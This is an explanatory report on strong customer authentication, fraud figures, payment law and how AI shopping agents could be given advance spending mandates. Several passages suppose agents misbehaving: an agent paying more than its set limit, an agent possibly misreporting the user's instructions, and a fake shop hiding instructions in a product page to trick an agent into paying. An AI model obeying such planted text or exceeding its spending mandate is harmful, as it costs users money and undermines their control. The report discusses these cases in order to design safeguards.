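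Under the text, the EBA is to balance fraud risk against the consumer's experience, particularly for low-value payments. Exemptions also remain optional, so an acquirer or merchant can't force an issuer to accept one.

The PSR makes the monitoring behind these decisions more important. The payer's provider must analyse each payment before executing it, and the payee's provider must do so before releasing the money. If the payer loses money, her provider must refund her unless it can show that both providers did this. The Council of the European Union's text also requires providers to exchange data about suspected fraudsters, so a bank's software will be able to use data from other banks. Providers must not share the data that describe a customer's typical behaviour.

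Under the compromise text, a provider will need objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud before it can hold a payment back on that ground, and an unusual payment order will not be enough by itself. A bank could still require SCA for an unusual purchase, as it may for any payment. Similarly, when an automated buyer behaves unusually, that may justify asking for confirmation without being enough to justify refusing the payment.

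The PSR also strengthens spending caps. Providers will have to let customers set a maximum amount for each payment or for a period, and may not change it unless the customer asks. When a payment would exceed the cap, the provider must refuse it, explain why and tell the customer how to change the cap. Raising a cap remotely will require SCA, and the increase will take effect only after four hours unless the customer has shortened or switched off the delay. With the four-hour delay in place, a thief who persuaded a customer to raise the cap would have to keep up the deception until the increase took effect.

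Fraud losses will also shift further towards the banks. The Paypers explains that a consumer who pays a fraudster posing as her own bank will be entitled to a full refund if she promptly notifies the bank and reports the fraud to the police. She may have passed SCA and approved the payment herself. Legal 500 notes that she loses this right if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which the provider would have to prove. The refund right does not cover investment or romance scams.

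The PSR will enter into force 20 days after its publication and apply 21 months later. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, The Paypers expects the main fraud rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The EBA will have a year from entry into force to submit its draft rules on exemptions, so providers may not see the proposed fraud rates and amounts until early 2028.

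## Do confirmations stop bad payments, and what do they cost?

The EBA will have several years of fraud figures to use when it drafts the new exemption rules. Payment providers report fraud twice a year and separate the payments that went through SCA from those that did not. These figures suggest that SCA prevents a lot of card fraud. They also show growing losses from payments that deceived customers approve themselves, where SCA is weakest.

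### Fraud with and without SCA

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EBA and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers January 2022 to December 2024 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Fraud there came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before, but only about €2 in every €100,000 paid.

| Type of payment, 2024 | Fraud rate by value | Fraud rate by number |
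| --- | --- | --- |
| All card payments | 0.033% | 0.015% |
| Remote card payments (mostly online) | 0.091% | 0.068% |
| Card payments in person | 0.007% | 0.003% |
| Credit transfers | 0.001% | 0.002% |

Credit transfers have the lowest fraud rate by value but the largest losses, because people and companies move large sums this way. Fraudulent transfers totaled €2.5 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for fraudulent card payments.

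Within the EEA, card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of card payments with it in 2024, both by value and by number. When the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. For credit transfers, however, the payments that went through SCA had the higher fraud rate.

Providers choose which transfers to exempt from SCA, and they choose safe ones. Many exempt transfers go between two accounts of the same customer or come from companies with their own secure payment systems, and neither is a promising target for a thief. Because payments with and without SCA were not assigned at random, the difference in their fraud rates is not good evidence that SCA halves card fraud but encourages transfer fraud.

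An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that, without any checks, 40 of every 100,000 risky transfers would be fraudulent, and 2 of every 100,000 low-risk ones. A bank requires SCA only for the risky transfers, and SCA stops three quarters of the fraud among them. The fraud rate is then 10 per 100,000 for checked transfers and 2 per 100,000 for exempt ones. Someone who compared the two groups would think the check multiplied fraud by five, when it actually prevented 30 frauds per 100,000 risky transfers.

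If providers also exempt the safest card payments, the true effect of SCA on cards could be larger than a factor of two. But the card figures have other problems. They combine contactless payments in shops, which have almost no fraud, with online payments, which have much more. And some payments skip SCA for reasons unrelated to low risk. The EBA and ECB give separate fraud rates for remote card payments, by value, according to why the provider didn't apply SCA:

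| Reason for skipping SCA | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Transaction risk analysis (TRA) | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Recurring payment | 0.14% | 0.13% |
| Merchant-initiated payment | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| Other, including payments reported as outside the SCA rules | 0.18% | 0.16% |

The EBA and ECB note that most of these rates are above the 0.033% average for all card payments, and they suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments likely to be exempt. But that average includes purchases in shops. The 0.091% rate for all remote card payments is a fairer comparison, and the rate for TRA payments was close to it. Risk scoring seems to have picked out payments that were no more prone to fraud than other remote payments, even without a check.

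Recurring and merchant-initiated payments had higher fraud rates. In both, the customer authenticates once at the start, and later payments go through without her, as with a subscription. These payments are the closest in the figures to an agent spending under a mandate, so their higher fraud rates are a reason for some caution. But advance consent may not be the cause, because the merchants who charge this way may attract more fraud anyway.

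### Comparisons across borders and over time

When the EBA (2025) announced the report, it said that card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require SCA. According to the full report, the comparison is with domestic payments. The missing requirement probably explains some of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it, because payments to merchants outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when they went through SCA.

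Australia has a similar gap. Cross-border purchases made up 3% of Australian card spending in 2024 but 51% of card fraud, according to Gefferie's payments newsletter, *The Authentication Challenge*. That implies a fraud rate about 34 times the domestic one. Gefferie notes that the cardholders, issuers and card networks are the same for both kinds of purchase, which rules out some explanations. But the merchants differ, as do their security tools, their goods and the thieves they attract.

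Following the same providers while the rules change is a better way to measure the effect of SCA. *The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023) did this for the Bank of Italy, using reports from more than 500 Italian providers. The data run from the second half of 2019 to the second half of 2021, a period in which much of Europe began to enforce SCA online. Cologgi estimated that SCA reduced the risk of fraud by 60% for remote card payments and by 80% for e-money (prepaid balances, such as those in some digital wallets).

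A 60% reduction means a payment without SCA carries 2.5 times the risk of one with it, close to the factor of two in the EEA figures. Cologgi also found that exempt payments were relatively safe and warned that credit transfers with and without SCA are not really comparable. The study is observational. Providers chose which payments to check, and the pandemic changed how people shopped during the same years.

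The staggered rollout of SCA could help separate its effect on fraud from the pandemic's. According to Elavon's *What has PSD2 and Strong Customer Authentication really achieved?*, a first group of 21 countries began in December 2020, a second group that included Germany and Ireland followed during 2021, and the UK came last in March 2022. Since the pandemic affected all of them, a researcher could compare monthly fraud in countries that had started with fraud in those that had not. Elavon, which processes card payments for merchants, instead compared online fraud before the first group started with online fraud after the UK did. It found a clear improvement but acknowledged that it couldn't remove the effect of the pandemic.

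In other countries, several reforms arrived together, which makes the effect of SCA hard to isolate. Australia and France both reduced remote card fraud, but the Kansas City Fed (2025), part of the US central banking system, credits a package of measures that included SCA, payment tokens, machine-learning risk models and real-time monitoring. An earlier Kansas City Fed analysis links a sharp fall in Australian fraud between 2018 and 2019 partly to a new industry framework, which requires SCA when fraud exceeds set thresholds. The framework began in July 2019, so it can have affected at most half of that year.

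Forter (2022), which sells fraud screening to merchants, concluded from its own data that fraud was still a problem after a year of enforcement. This is consistent with Cologgi's finding of a 60% cut, which would leave 40% of the fraud in place. SCA seems likely to prevent at least half of the fraud on the online card payments it covers, though the exact figure is uncertain.

### When the payer approves the fraud

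SCA makes it hard for a thief to impersonate a customer, but a fraudster can get around it by persuading the real customer to pay. Suppose a man phones a woman, claims to work for her bank, and says criminals have got into her account. He asks her to move €2,000 to a "safe" account. She opens her banking app, sees the amount and payee she expects, and confirms with her fingerprint. The authentication correctly verifies that she approved the payment, but she still loses the money.

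The EBA and ECB call this "manipulation of the payer", while Irish and British regulators call it authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Its share of credit transfer fraud rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024 by value, and from 55% to 71% by number. Fraudulent transfers totalled €2.5 billion in 2024, so it accounted for about €1.85 billion, or about 44% of all payment fraud in the EEA that year. It made up only about 9% of remote card fraud by value and 2% by number.

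Ireland's central bank has a similar, more recent figure. APP fraud now accounts for 45% of the country's payment fraud by value (€74.8 million), up from 35% in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

Euro area fraud rose by 8% year on year in the second half of 2025, to €1.9 billion. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), which draws on figures from the Central Bank of Cyprus, shows that credit transfers drove the increase, with transfer fraud up about 15% and card fraud down slightly. The central bank attributed 70% of transfer fraud cases to manipulation of the payer.

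SCA may have contributed to this growth by making stolen card details less useful and deception more attractive. The figures aren't enough to establish this, because fraudsters have also gained better tools. According to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026), the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, warns that criminals increasingly combine social engineering with malware and legitimate authentication processes. The Council also says AI helps them write personalised messages and impersonate bank staff.

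In 2024, customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion that providers recorded as losses on credit transfers, compared with 38% of losses on cards. The EBA and ECB think one reason may be that some banks treat every payment that passed SCA as one the customer authorised. When the check doesn't stop a fraudster who has deceived a customer, the bank can then use the record of that check as a reason not to refund her. The refund right in the PSR should help victims of fraudsters who pose as their bank.

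A confirmation of an agent's purchase can fail in the same way. If a fake shop fools the agent, the user may approve the purchase because she sees a plausible name, the item she wanted and a reasonable price. Information she didn't already have might help, such as a warning that the shop's website is three days old.

### What a challenge costs

The cost of SCA is harder to measure than its benefits. The fraud report counts payments and fraudulent payments, so it doesn't capture purchases that honest shoppers abandon at the challenge. In *Innovation in customer authentication methods, card-based internet payments and user experience*, Ardizzi (2017) noted that very few studies had measured how new authentication methods affect online sales. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell payment or fraud services and have an interest in making the losses look large.

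The highest figures come from the early days of enforcement. Payments Industry Intelligence's trade article *One year on from enforcement* claims that merchants in some cases lose 26–39% of the transactions that go through 3-D Secure. Some shoppers type the wrong passcode, and others receive it after it has expired. Not all of these failed transactions are lost sales, because some of the buyers were presumably thieves, whom the challenge was supposed to stop, and some honest buyers will have tried again and succeeded.

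Forter's more recent *EMEA Research Report* (2026) gives a much lower figure. It describes a clothing merchant whose completion rate rose by 1.7% after it raised its exemption rate from 2.5% to 93%. Forter sells the tools that merchants use to claim exemptions, so it had every reason to choose a flattering example. If this merchant had been losing a quarter of its sales to challenges, removing most of the challenges should have raised its completion rate far more.

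The 1.7% figure still may not reflect the general cost of SCA, because it comes from one merchant. Many of that merchant's payments may already have taken the frictionless route before the change, and issuers can require a challenge even when a merchant asks for an exemption. Shops with older customers, or in countries where banking apps work badly, could lose much more.

Even a small change in completed sales can matter more to a merchant than fraud does. Suppose a shop sells €680,000 of goods a year online with a fraud rate of 0.09%, so that fraud comes to about €610. Dropping all challenges raises sales by 1.7%, or about €11,600, and multiplies fraud by 2.5, which adds about €920. If the shop keeps 10% of its sales as profit, the extra sales earn it €1,160. It comes out ahead, but only by about €240, and a shop with a 5% margin would lose money. (This assumes the shop bears the whole fraud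 loss, which depends on who skipped the check.)

The cost to the economy is smaller than the sum of the merchants' losses. Stripe's *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe* reports that 52% of online shoppers who abandon a purchase buy from a competitor instead, so their purchases still happen. Before SCA took effect, Stripe publicised a forecast that it would cost Europe €57 billion in economic activity. That figure is weak evidence of what SCA has cost since, because it was a prediction and Stripe sells payment processing to online businesses.

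### What repetition does to attention

When questions are frequent, people may also keep answering but stop reading them, a problem that sales figures don't capture. Psychologists call this *habituation*, a response that weakens as something is repeated, and computer security researchers have studied it for years.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments. The first used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how participants responded to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell as the warnings recurred and partly recovered overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings changed in appearance.

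People do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings that real users saw in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with a third of Firefox's. Repetition may partly explain this difference, because Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again. Certificate warnings are also often false alarms, so ignoring them is frequently the right decision.

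Attackers exploit repeated requests. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. Uber said the contractor eventually accepted one. A single incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a person can correctly refuse several times and still let the attacker in. A payment agent that can resubmit a refused purchase creates the same risk, even without an attacker.

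### What approval rates can tell us

The most direct data on agents come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or changes files. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to introduce a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to present them as a formality.

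Most requests may deserve approval, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users click "yes" without looking. Here are three hypothetical users who each receive 1,000 requests and approve 930.

| User | Bad requests received | Bad requests refused | Bad requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads everything carefully | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Notices half of the problems | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Refuses 7% at random | 100 | 7 | 93 |

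The first and third users approve the same share of requests, but the first stops every bad payment, while the third is almost useless as a safeguard. The third also refuses 63 legitimate requests.

Changes in behaviour over time are a little more informative. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Habituation could explain this, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which needed more correction.

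These figures may not carry over to shopping. A programmer can often undo a bad edit in seconds, but a buyer who approves the wrong flight may lose the whole fare, so people might read payment requests more carefully. However, they might read them less carefully if the agent usually makes cheap, routine purchases.

To measure attention, a researcher has to know which requests were bad. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and counting how many the screeners miss. A payment company could test users who agreed to take part by occasionally showing them a purchase with the wrong size or an inflated delivery charge, cancelling it before any money moved, and recording whether they noticed. It could also vary how often the agent asks, to learn how quickly people stop reading.

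## Can a payer lawfully approve an agent's payments in advance?

If frequent requests wear down a user's attention, she could approve many payments at once, before the agent makes them. Under EU and UK law, she can consent in advance, so she may agree on Monday to a purchase that the agent completes on Wednesday. Authenticating the payment in advance is harder, because the standard check ties her approval to one amount and one payee, and she may not yet know either on Monday.

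### Advance approvals that banks already accept

People have long approved payments in advance, mostly for bills and subscriptions. Five existing arrangements come close to what an agent needs.

| Arrangement | What the payer authenticates once | What may vary afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted payee (EU and UK) | Adding the payee to a list at her bank | Amount, timing and goods |
| Recurring payment (EU and UK) | A series of equal payments to one payee | Nothing but the date |
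| Merchant-initiated card payment (EU and UK) | An agreement that lets one merchant charge her card | Amount and timing, within the agreement |
| Variable recurring payment (UK) | A mandate at her bank, with a cap per payment and per period | Amount and timing, within the caps |
| E-mandate (India) | A mandate for one merchant, with a fixed or maximum amount | Amount and timing, up to the maximum |

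Under Article 13 of the European Commission's regulation, a bank may skip SCA for payments to payees on a customer's trusted list. The customer must still go through SCA to create or change the list. Article 13 doesn't limit the amount or number of these payments, so she could pay a trusted supermarket €2,000 without SCA. Remote card payments to trusted payees had the lowest fraud rate of any exempt group in the 2024 figures, though customers presumably list shops they already know to be honest.

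Article 14 is much narrower. It covers a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and the customer authenticates when she sets up the series, changes it or makes the first payment. A €12 monthly subscription qualifies. If the price rises to €13, she has to authenticate again.

PSD2 requires SCA when the *payer* initiates an electronic payment, so it doesn't apply to merchant-initiated payments, in which a merchant charges a card under an earlier agreement. The customer must normally pass SCA when she makes that agreement online. A phone company can then charge her €31 one month and €44 the next. In return, PSD2 lets her claim a refund within eight weeks if the agreement didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected.

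UK variable recurring payments are bank transfers rather than card payments. A customer might allow a company to take up to £60 at a time and £200 a month, and her bank refuses any payment over either cap. At first, the largest UK banks had to offer this only for transfers between a customer's own accounts. According to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), payments for other purposes began this year under a new scheme. The government also plans to give licensed payment initiation firms, which send payment instructions to a customer's bank on her behalf, a legal right to lodge a mandate for a series of payments with the bank at her request.

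India's e-mandates combine a cap with an approval threshold. The customer sets a maximum that no payment under the mandate may exceed. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, sets the threshold above which she must authenticate each payment. It raised this threshold to 15,000 rupees in 2022 and later to 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. The issuer must also notify her at least 24 hours before each payment, so that she can opt out. In 2024, the Reserve Bank waived this notice for automatic top-ups of road-toll tags and transit cards, because a driver whose balance runs low at a toll booth can't wait a day. A day's notice would also be too slow for an agent waiting to buy when a price drops.

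### Why the approval must name an amount and a payee

When a payer initiates a payment online, strong customer authentication must produce a code specific to one amount and one payee. This rule is called dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of the Commission's regulation, the payer's bank must also make her aware of the amount and the payee, and any change to either invalidates the code.

This works when the seller and price are already known, but not when an agent shops around. In the earlier shoe example, suppose the user will accept any seller whose price drops below $100. Her bank can't produce a code on Monday for a seller and price that nobody knows yet. A code for "up to $100 at any shop" would still prove who she was, but a thief who obtained it could pay himself $100.

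Two rules in the regulation allow a little more flexibility about the amount, but neither lets the payer leave the payee open. Under the first, when a hotel blocks money on a card before the final bill is known, the code covers the exact amount the guest agreed to block. The second lets a payer approve a batch of transfers with one code, which must cover the total and the payees she specified.

Letting the agent reuse an earlier check, stored as a token, doesn't clearly solve this. The solicitor David Tilbury suggests this approach in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, but he notes that the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. An earlier check can't make her aware of a price set later. Solicitors Journal warns that such an arrangement must meet the SCA requirements "in substance as well as form". Without an exemption, it probably doesn't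 meet them if the payee hasn't been chosen at the time of the check.

The agent can't simply authenticate in the user's place either. Under PSD2, a password counts towards SCA only if nobody but the user knows it, so a password shared with the agent doesn't count, and the agent has no fingerprint to use instead. Ashurst's *AI Powered Payment Agents* notes that sharing the password may also break the user's contract with her bank. PSD2 also requires her to take reasonable steps to keep her credentials safe.

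### Testing an agent that shops around

In this example, an agent buys dog food, printer ink and shoes for a household, spending at most €300 a month. The table covers a user who has set up each arrangement with her two regular shops, and it leaves out differences in currency.

| Arrangement | Dog food, €35 a month, usual shop | Printer ink, about €60, usual shop | Shoes, €95, a shop new to her |
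| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted payee | Works | Works | Fails |
| Recurring payment | Works until the price changes | Fails | Fails |
| Merchant-initiated payment | Works if the shop initiates the charge | Works if the shop initiates the charge | Fails |
| Variable recurring payment | Works within the caps | Works within the caps | Fails |
| Indian e-mandate | Works with a day's notice | Works with a day's notice | Fails |

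None of these arrangements covers the shoe purchase, because each one, at least in its usual form, starts with a payee the user has chosen. The agent can't add the new shop to her trusted list, because changing the list requires SCA.

Her issuer might still exempt the €95 payment under transaction risk analysis, which doesn't require a known payee. But the payment would have to look normal for her, and a first purchase from an unfamiliar shop at three in the morning may not. An exemption would also only remove the bank's duty to authenticate her, and would not count as her consent to the payment.

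Merchant-initiated payments also pose a difficulty, even at the regular shops, because the EBA says the merchant must initiate the payment without the payer's involvement. If the agent picks the ink and presses "buy", it is acting for the payer, and the payment starts to look like one she initiated herself. Ashurst lists both trusted payees and merchant-initiated payments among the exceptions that agents could use, but also describes firms as testing the limits of the current rules.

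One workaround is for the agent's operator to buy the shoes from the shop and then charge the user, so that every purchase is a payment to the same company and she needs to approve only one payee. This may satisfy Article 13, but it removes much of the protection. A trusted list works by restricting where money can go, and it restricts very little if it includes a company that will buy anything from anyone.

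The operator would also have to work out whether it needs a payment licence. EU law exempts some commercial agents, meaning people or firms that negotiate or conclude purchases for somebody else. Under the Council of the European Union's compromise text for the PSR, the exemption would apply only to an agent acting for either the payer or the payee, but not both, so a shopping service that also represented the shops would have a weaker claim to it.

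### Does the law need new rules?

Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that the problem in the EU is how to implement agent payments, not whether they are permissible. On this view, firms can build a compliant system from existing rules on consent, authentication and liability by limiting whom the agent can pay and how much, and by recording what the user approved and what the agent did. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether anyone can prove that the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing.

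Some of the lawyers and payment specialists who met in London in June held a similar view. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records their views, which aren't necessarily the firm's own. Several saw agents as a further step in automation and pointed out that the law already handles automated trading. One argument was that the rules for payment initiation firms fit a consumer agent with a clear mandate. Choosing a pair of shoes isn't a regulated activity, but initiating the payment is, so the agent's operator would need a licence or a licensed partner. This approach is promising for bank transfers but helps less with card payments, which those rules don't generally cover.

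Other participants said that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) likewise notes that no current rules explicitly cover authentication initiated by anything other than a human, and suggests that firms may need guidance from regulators. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* (July 2026) expects new rules on consent, authentication and liability. It proposes either tokens limited by time and scope or new technical standards for delegated authority. Merchants might also have to check an agent's authority before a sale.

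Pinsent Masons is thus a source for both positions, since Tilbury had described ways to comply under the current rules. They are compatible because a lawful workaround can still suit agents badly.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much the agent decides. The roundtable compared "if I board a train, pay for it" with "find me the best price". The first instruction more or less fixes the payee, and existing law can probably handle it. The second leaves the payee open, and better record-keeping can't fix that because the user never saw the payee. A contract also can't release the bank from its legal duty to apply SCA. The case for changing the rules seems stronger for agents that shop around.

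A regulator could change the dynamic linking rule so that a code covers a maximum amount and a described class of shops. That would make a stolen code more useful to a thief, so the bank would need another way to verify the agent and the seller.

### Who bears the loss?

A payment that satisfies the authentication rules can still lead to a dispute about money. In the EU and UK, the outcome of such a dispute depends mainly on whether the payer authorised the payment. US law applies a similar test but is less generous to people who delegate their spending.

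| What happened | EU and UK | US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger used the agent | Usually the bank | Usually the bank |
| The agent paid $520 under a $500 limit | Unsettled, with a good case against the bank if it accepted the limit | Probably the payer |
| The agent bought the wrong item within the limit | The payer, unless she can return it | The payer, unless she can return it |

These are only the initial answers under the payment rules. A bank that refunds a customer may then recover the money from a merchant or another provider, and the customer may have a separate claim against the agent's operator.

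**A stranger uses the agent.** If a thief gets into a user's account with the agent and orders a camera, the user hasn't consented to the payment, so under PSD2 her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. If the bank required SCA, she may have to bear up to €50 of the loss (£35 in the UK), or all of it if she was grossly negligent. The bank might argue that giving an agent her credentials was negligent, which is a good reason for agents to use payment tokens instead.

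In the US, Regulation Z covers credit cards and limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. Under Regulation E, a customer who promptly reports a stolen card also loses at most $50, but she can lose $500 or more if she waits.

The answer is less clear if nobody breaks into the account. A fake shop might hide instructions in a product page that trick the user's agent into paying. Freshfields suggests that regulators could borrow from the UK scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which the sending provider refunds the customer in most cases and splits the cost equally with the receiving provider, up to £85,000. That scheme covers bank transfers, and Pinsent Masons expects it will need to be extended to agents that a fraudster has manipulated.

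Banks have reason to worry about this, because an attack that works on one agent may work on thousands of copies at once. Roundtable participants also feared that banks would have to pay for faults in unregulated AI products, because banks are the firms financial regulators can reach.

An agent might pay $520 when its limit is $500. The Clifford Chance roundtable discussed almost the same case, a £202 product under a £200 limit, and didn't resolve it. Ashurst also considers it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate.

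Whether the bank knew about the limit probably matters. Under PSD2, the payer gives consent in the form that she and her payment provider have agreed. If her bank accepted a mandate with a $500 cap, she has a strong argument that the $520 payment was unauthorised. The bank would then owe her the whole $520, not just the extra $20, though she probably could not keep the goods as well. If she mentioned the limit only in a chat with the agent, the bank may never have seen it and could argue that she had agreed to treat any payment made with the agent's token as her own. If that argument succeeded, she would have to seek the money from the operator.

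The same rule creates a risk for banks. Ashurst points out that consent may be insufficient if the customer agreed to the agent's use of her card only with a merchant or another third party. Even a payment within her limit might then be unauthorised as far as the issuer is concerned. Issuers therefore have good reason to cover agents' payments in their own contracts with customers.

A customer who did authorise the payment may have another way to get a refund. The PSD2 refund right for unexpectedly high charges also covers payments that the payer initiates through a merchant, such as ordinary card purchases. If her approval left the exact price open, she could argue that $520 was more than she could reasonably have expected after setting a limit of $500. No court appears to have considered this argument in a case involving an AI agent.

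US law looks worse for the payer. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives her card to someone, such as a relative, and lets that person make payments is fully liable if they spend more than she allowed, unless she had already told the bank that they no longer had permission. The commentary on Regulation Z takes the same approach to credit cards.

Unlike a relative, an AI agent isn't a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent's operator as the person who exceeded the permission, and the user would then probably bear the $520. Or it could treat the agent as a tool with which she made the payment herself. The transfer still wouldn't be unauthorised, because an unauthorised transfer must come from somebody other than the consumer. She also receives the goods, and under both regulations a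 payment is unauthorised only if it brings the consumer no benefit. Neither regulation mentions AI agents, and there appears to be no ruling on which analogy applies.

The US restricts advance approval less because it has no general equivalent of SCA. Regulation E has rules for preauthorised transfers that recur at "substantially regular intervals". When the amount varies, the consumer has a right to notice ten days before the transfer. She may choose to receive notice only when the amount falls outside a range. This is close to an approval threshold, except that the payment goes ahead unless she stops it. These rules would rarely cover an agent that buys whenever it finds a bargain, because it doesn't pay at regular intervals.

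**The agent buys the wrong item within the limit.** The user asked for size 39 shoes, and the agent paid $95 for size 41. She authorised a payment of this kind, so payment law gives her little help in Europe or the US. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so it hasn't broken its contract. In the EU and UK, she can usually cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days, though she may have to pay the return postage. The right to cancel has exceptions, such as hotel bookings for fixed dates. The US has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase, so she would depend on the shop's policy.

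The remaining party is the operator of the agent. Pinsent Masons found no guidance on who is responsible when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads an instruction, and Tilbury wants this settled by contract. In its July analysis, the firm proposes a two-stage test in which a regulator or court would ask whether the user authorised the agent, then whether each payment stayed within the limits she set. The test would give clear answers for the stranger and the $520 payment, but it would treat the wrong shoes as authorised if her only limit was an amount.

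### What regulators have said

UK authorities have moved from general interest to specific questions during 2026. In a March report, the FCA said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (quoted in Payment Expert, *FCA 2026 Payments Regulatory Priorities report*, 2026).

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, was more explicit about the limits of asking. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank conference on 29 June, she said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". In a passage that Pinsent Masons reproduces, she also named consent to multiple transactions and liability for erroneous ones among the biggest issues.

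A week later, the FCA published the Mills Review, a report by its executive director Sheldon Mills on AI in retail finance. The review found the existing framework broadly sound but likely to come under strain as agents gain autonomy, according to CMS's *The Mills Review*. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change in retail financial* (2026) reports that the review's recommendations include work on permissions, authentication and consumer control.

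HM Treasury took the most concrete step on 14 July with a consultation. It acknowledges that UK payment regulations predate modern AI and "may not fully facilitate" agents, and asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government had already committed to start revoking the SCA provisions in those regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. The FCA could then reconsider dynamic linking for agents, though the Treasury hasn't proposed a specific replacement.

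The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*. A timeline in The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* schedules the Treasury's response for the last quarter of 2026 and the FCA's policy statements for 2027–2028.

The EU has said less about agents specifically. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that in November 2025 the EBA found no immediate need for new guidelines after comparing the EU's AI Act with banking and payments law. We can't infer from this whether the EBA thinks SCA works for agents.

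The coming PSR may help a little. Arthur Cox expects it to clarify the treatment of merchant-initiated payments. The lawyers Zammit and Savona report that the compromise text gives an express legal basis to delegated authentication, in which a merchant or another third party applies SCA on the issuer's behalf. An agent's operator might use this to run the check in its own app. But delegation only changes who checks the user, who would still have to be there to respond.

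## How does a signed mandate express a spending limit?

If a user isn't there when her agent pays, the shop and the bank need other evidence of what she agreed to. Her chat with the agent is poor evidence because they can't see it and the agent might misreport it. Google and Mastercard have each published a format for a signed record of her instructions, which the agent presents when paying. Both formats can include a maximum amount, which software can compare with the payment without interpreting what she said.

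### Checkout mandates and payment mandates

The first version of AP2, from September 2025, had three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate recorded what the agent could buy while the user was absent, a cart mandate recorded a specific basket and price, and a payment mandate showed the card network and the issuer that an agent was involved.

Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent pays, to whom and from which card or account, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be open, stating conditions before anyone knows the exact purchase, or closed, covering one exact purchase at one exact price. If the human is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. Otherwise, she approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later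 signs the closed ones.

The split helps hide the user's limit from the shop. A shop that knew a user would pay up to $200 might be tempted to charge her $199. But the shop's payment processor may see the payment mandate, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows one company to be both shop and processor.

Google released version 0.2 of AP2 when it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys. Glenbrook's *We’re Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* quotes Google's example of a human-not-present payment, in which an agent buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would draw on both AP2 and Mastercard's format, Verifiable Intent. Neither is a finished FIDO standard, and *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as a foundation that the alliance's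 payments working group will evaluate and develop. The FIDO Alliance says members from Visa and Mastercard chair that group, so the main card networks will have a large say in the result.

### One purchase, step by step

In the specification's example, a user is willing to pay up to $200 for limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9, and the agent finds a pair for $199. When the user is not present, the purchase works as follows.

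1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the sneakers and one permitted shop, and the payment mandate sets the $200 maximum and names the same shop.
2. The trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows the user these conditions. She authenticates, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the total.
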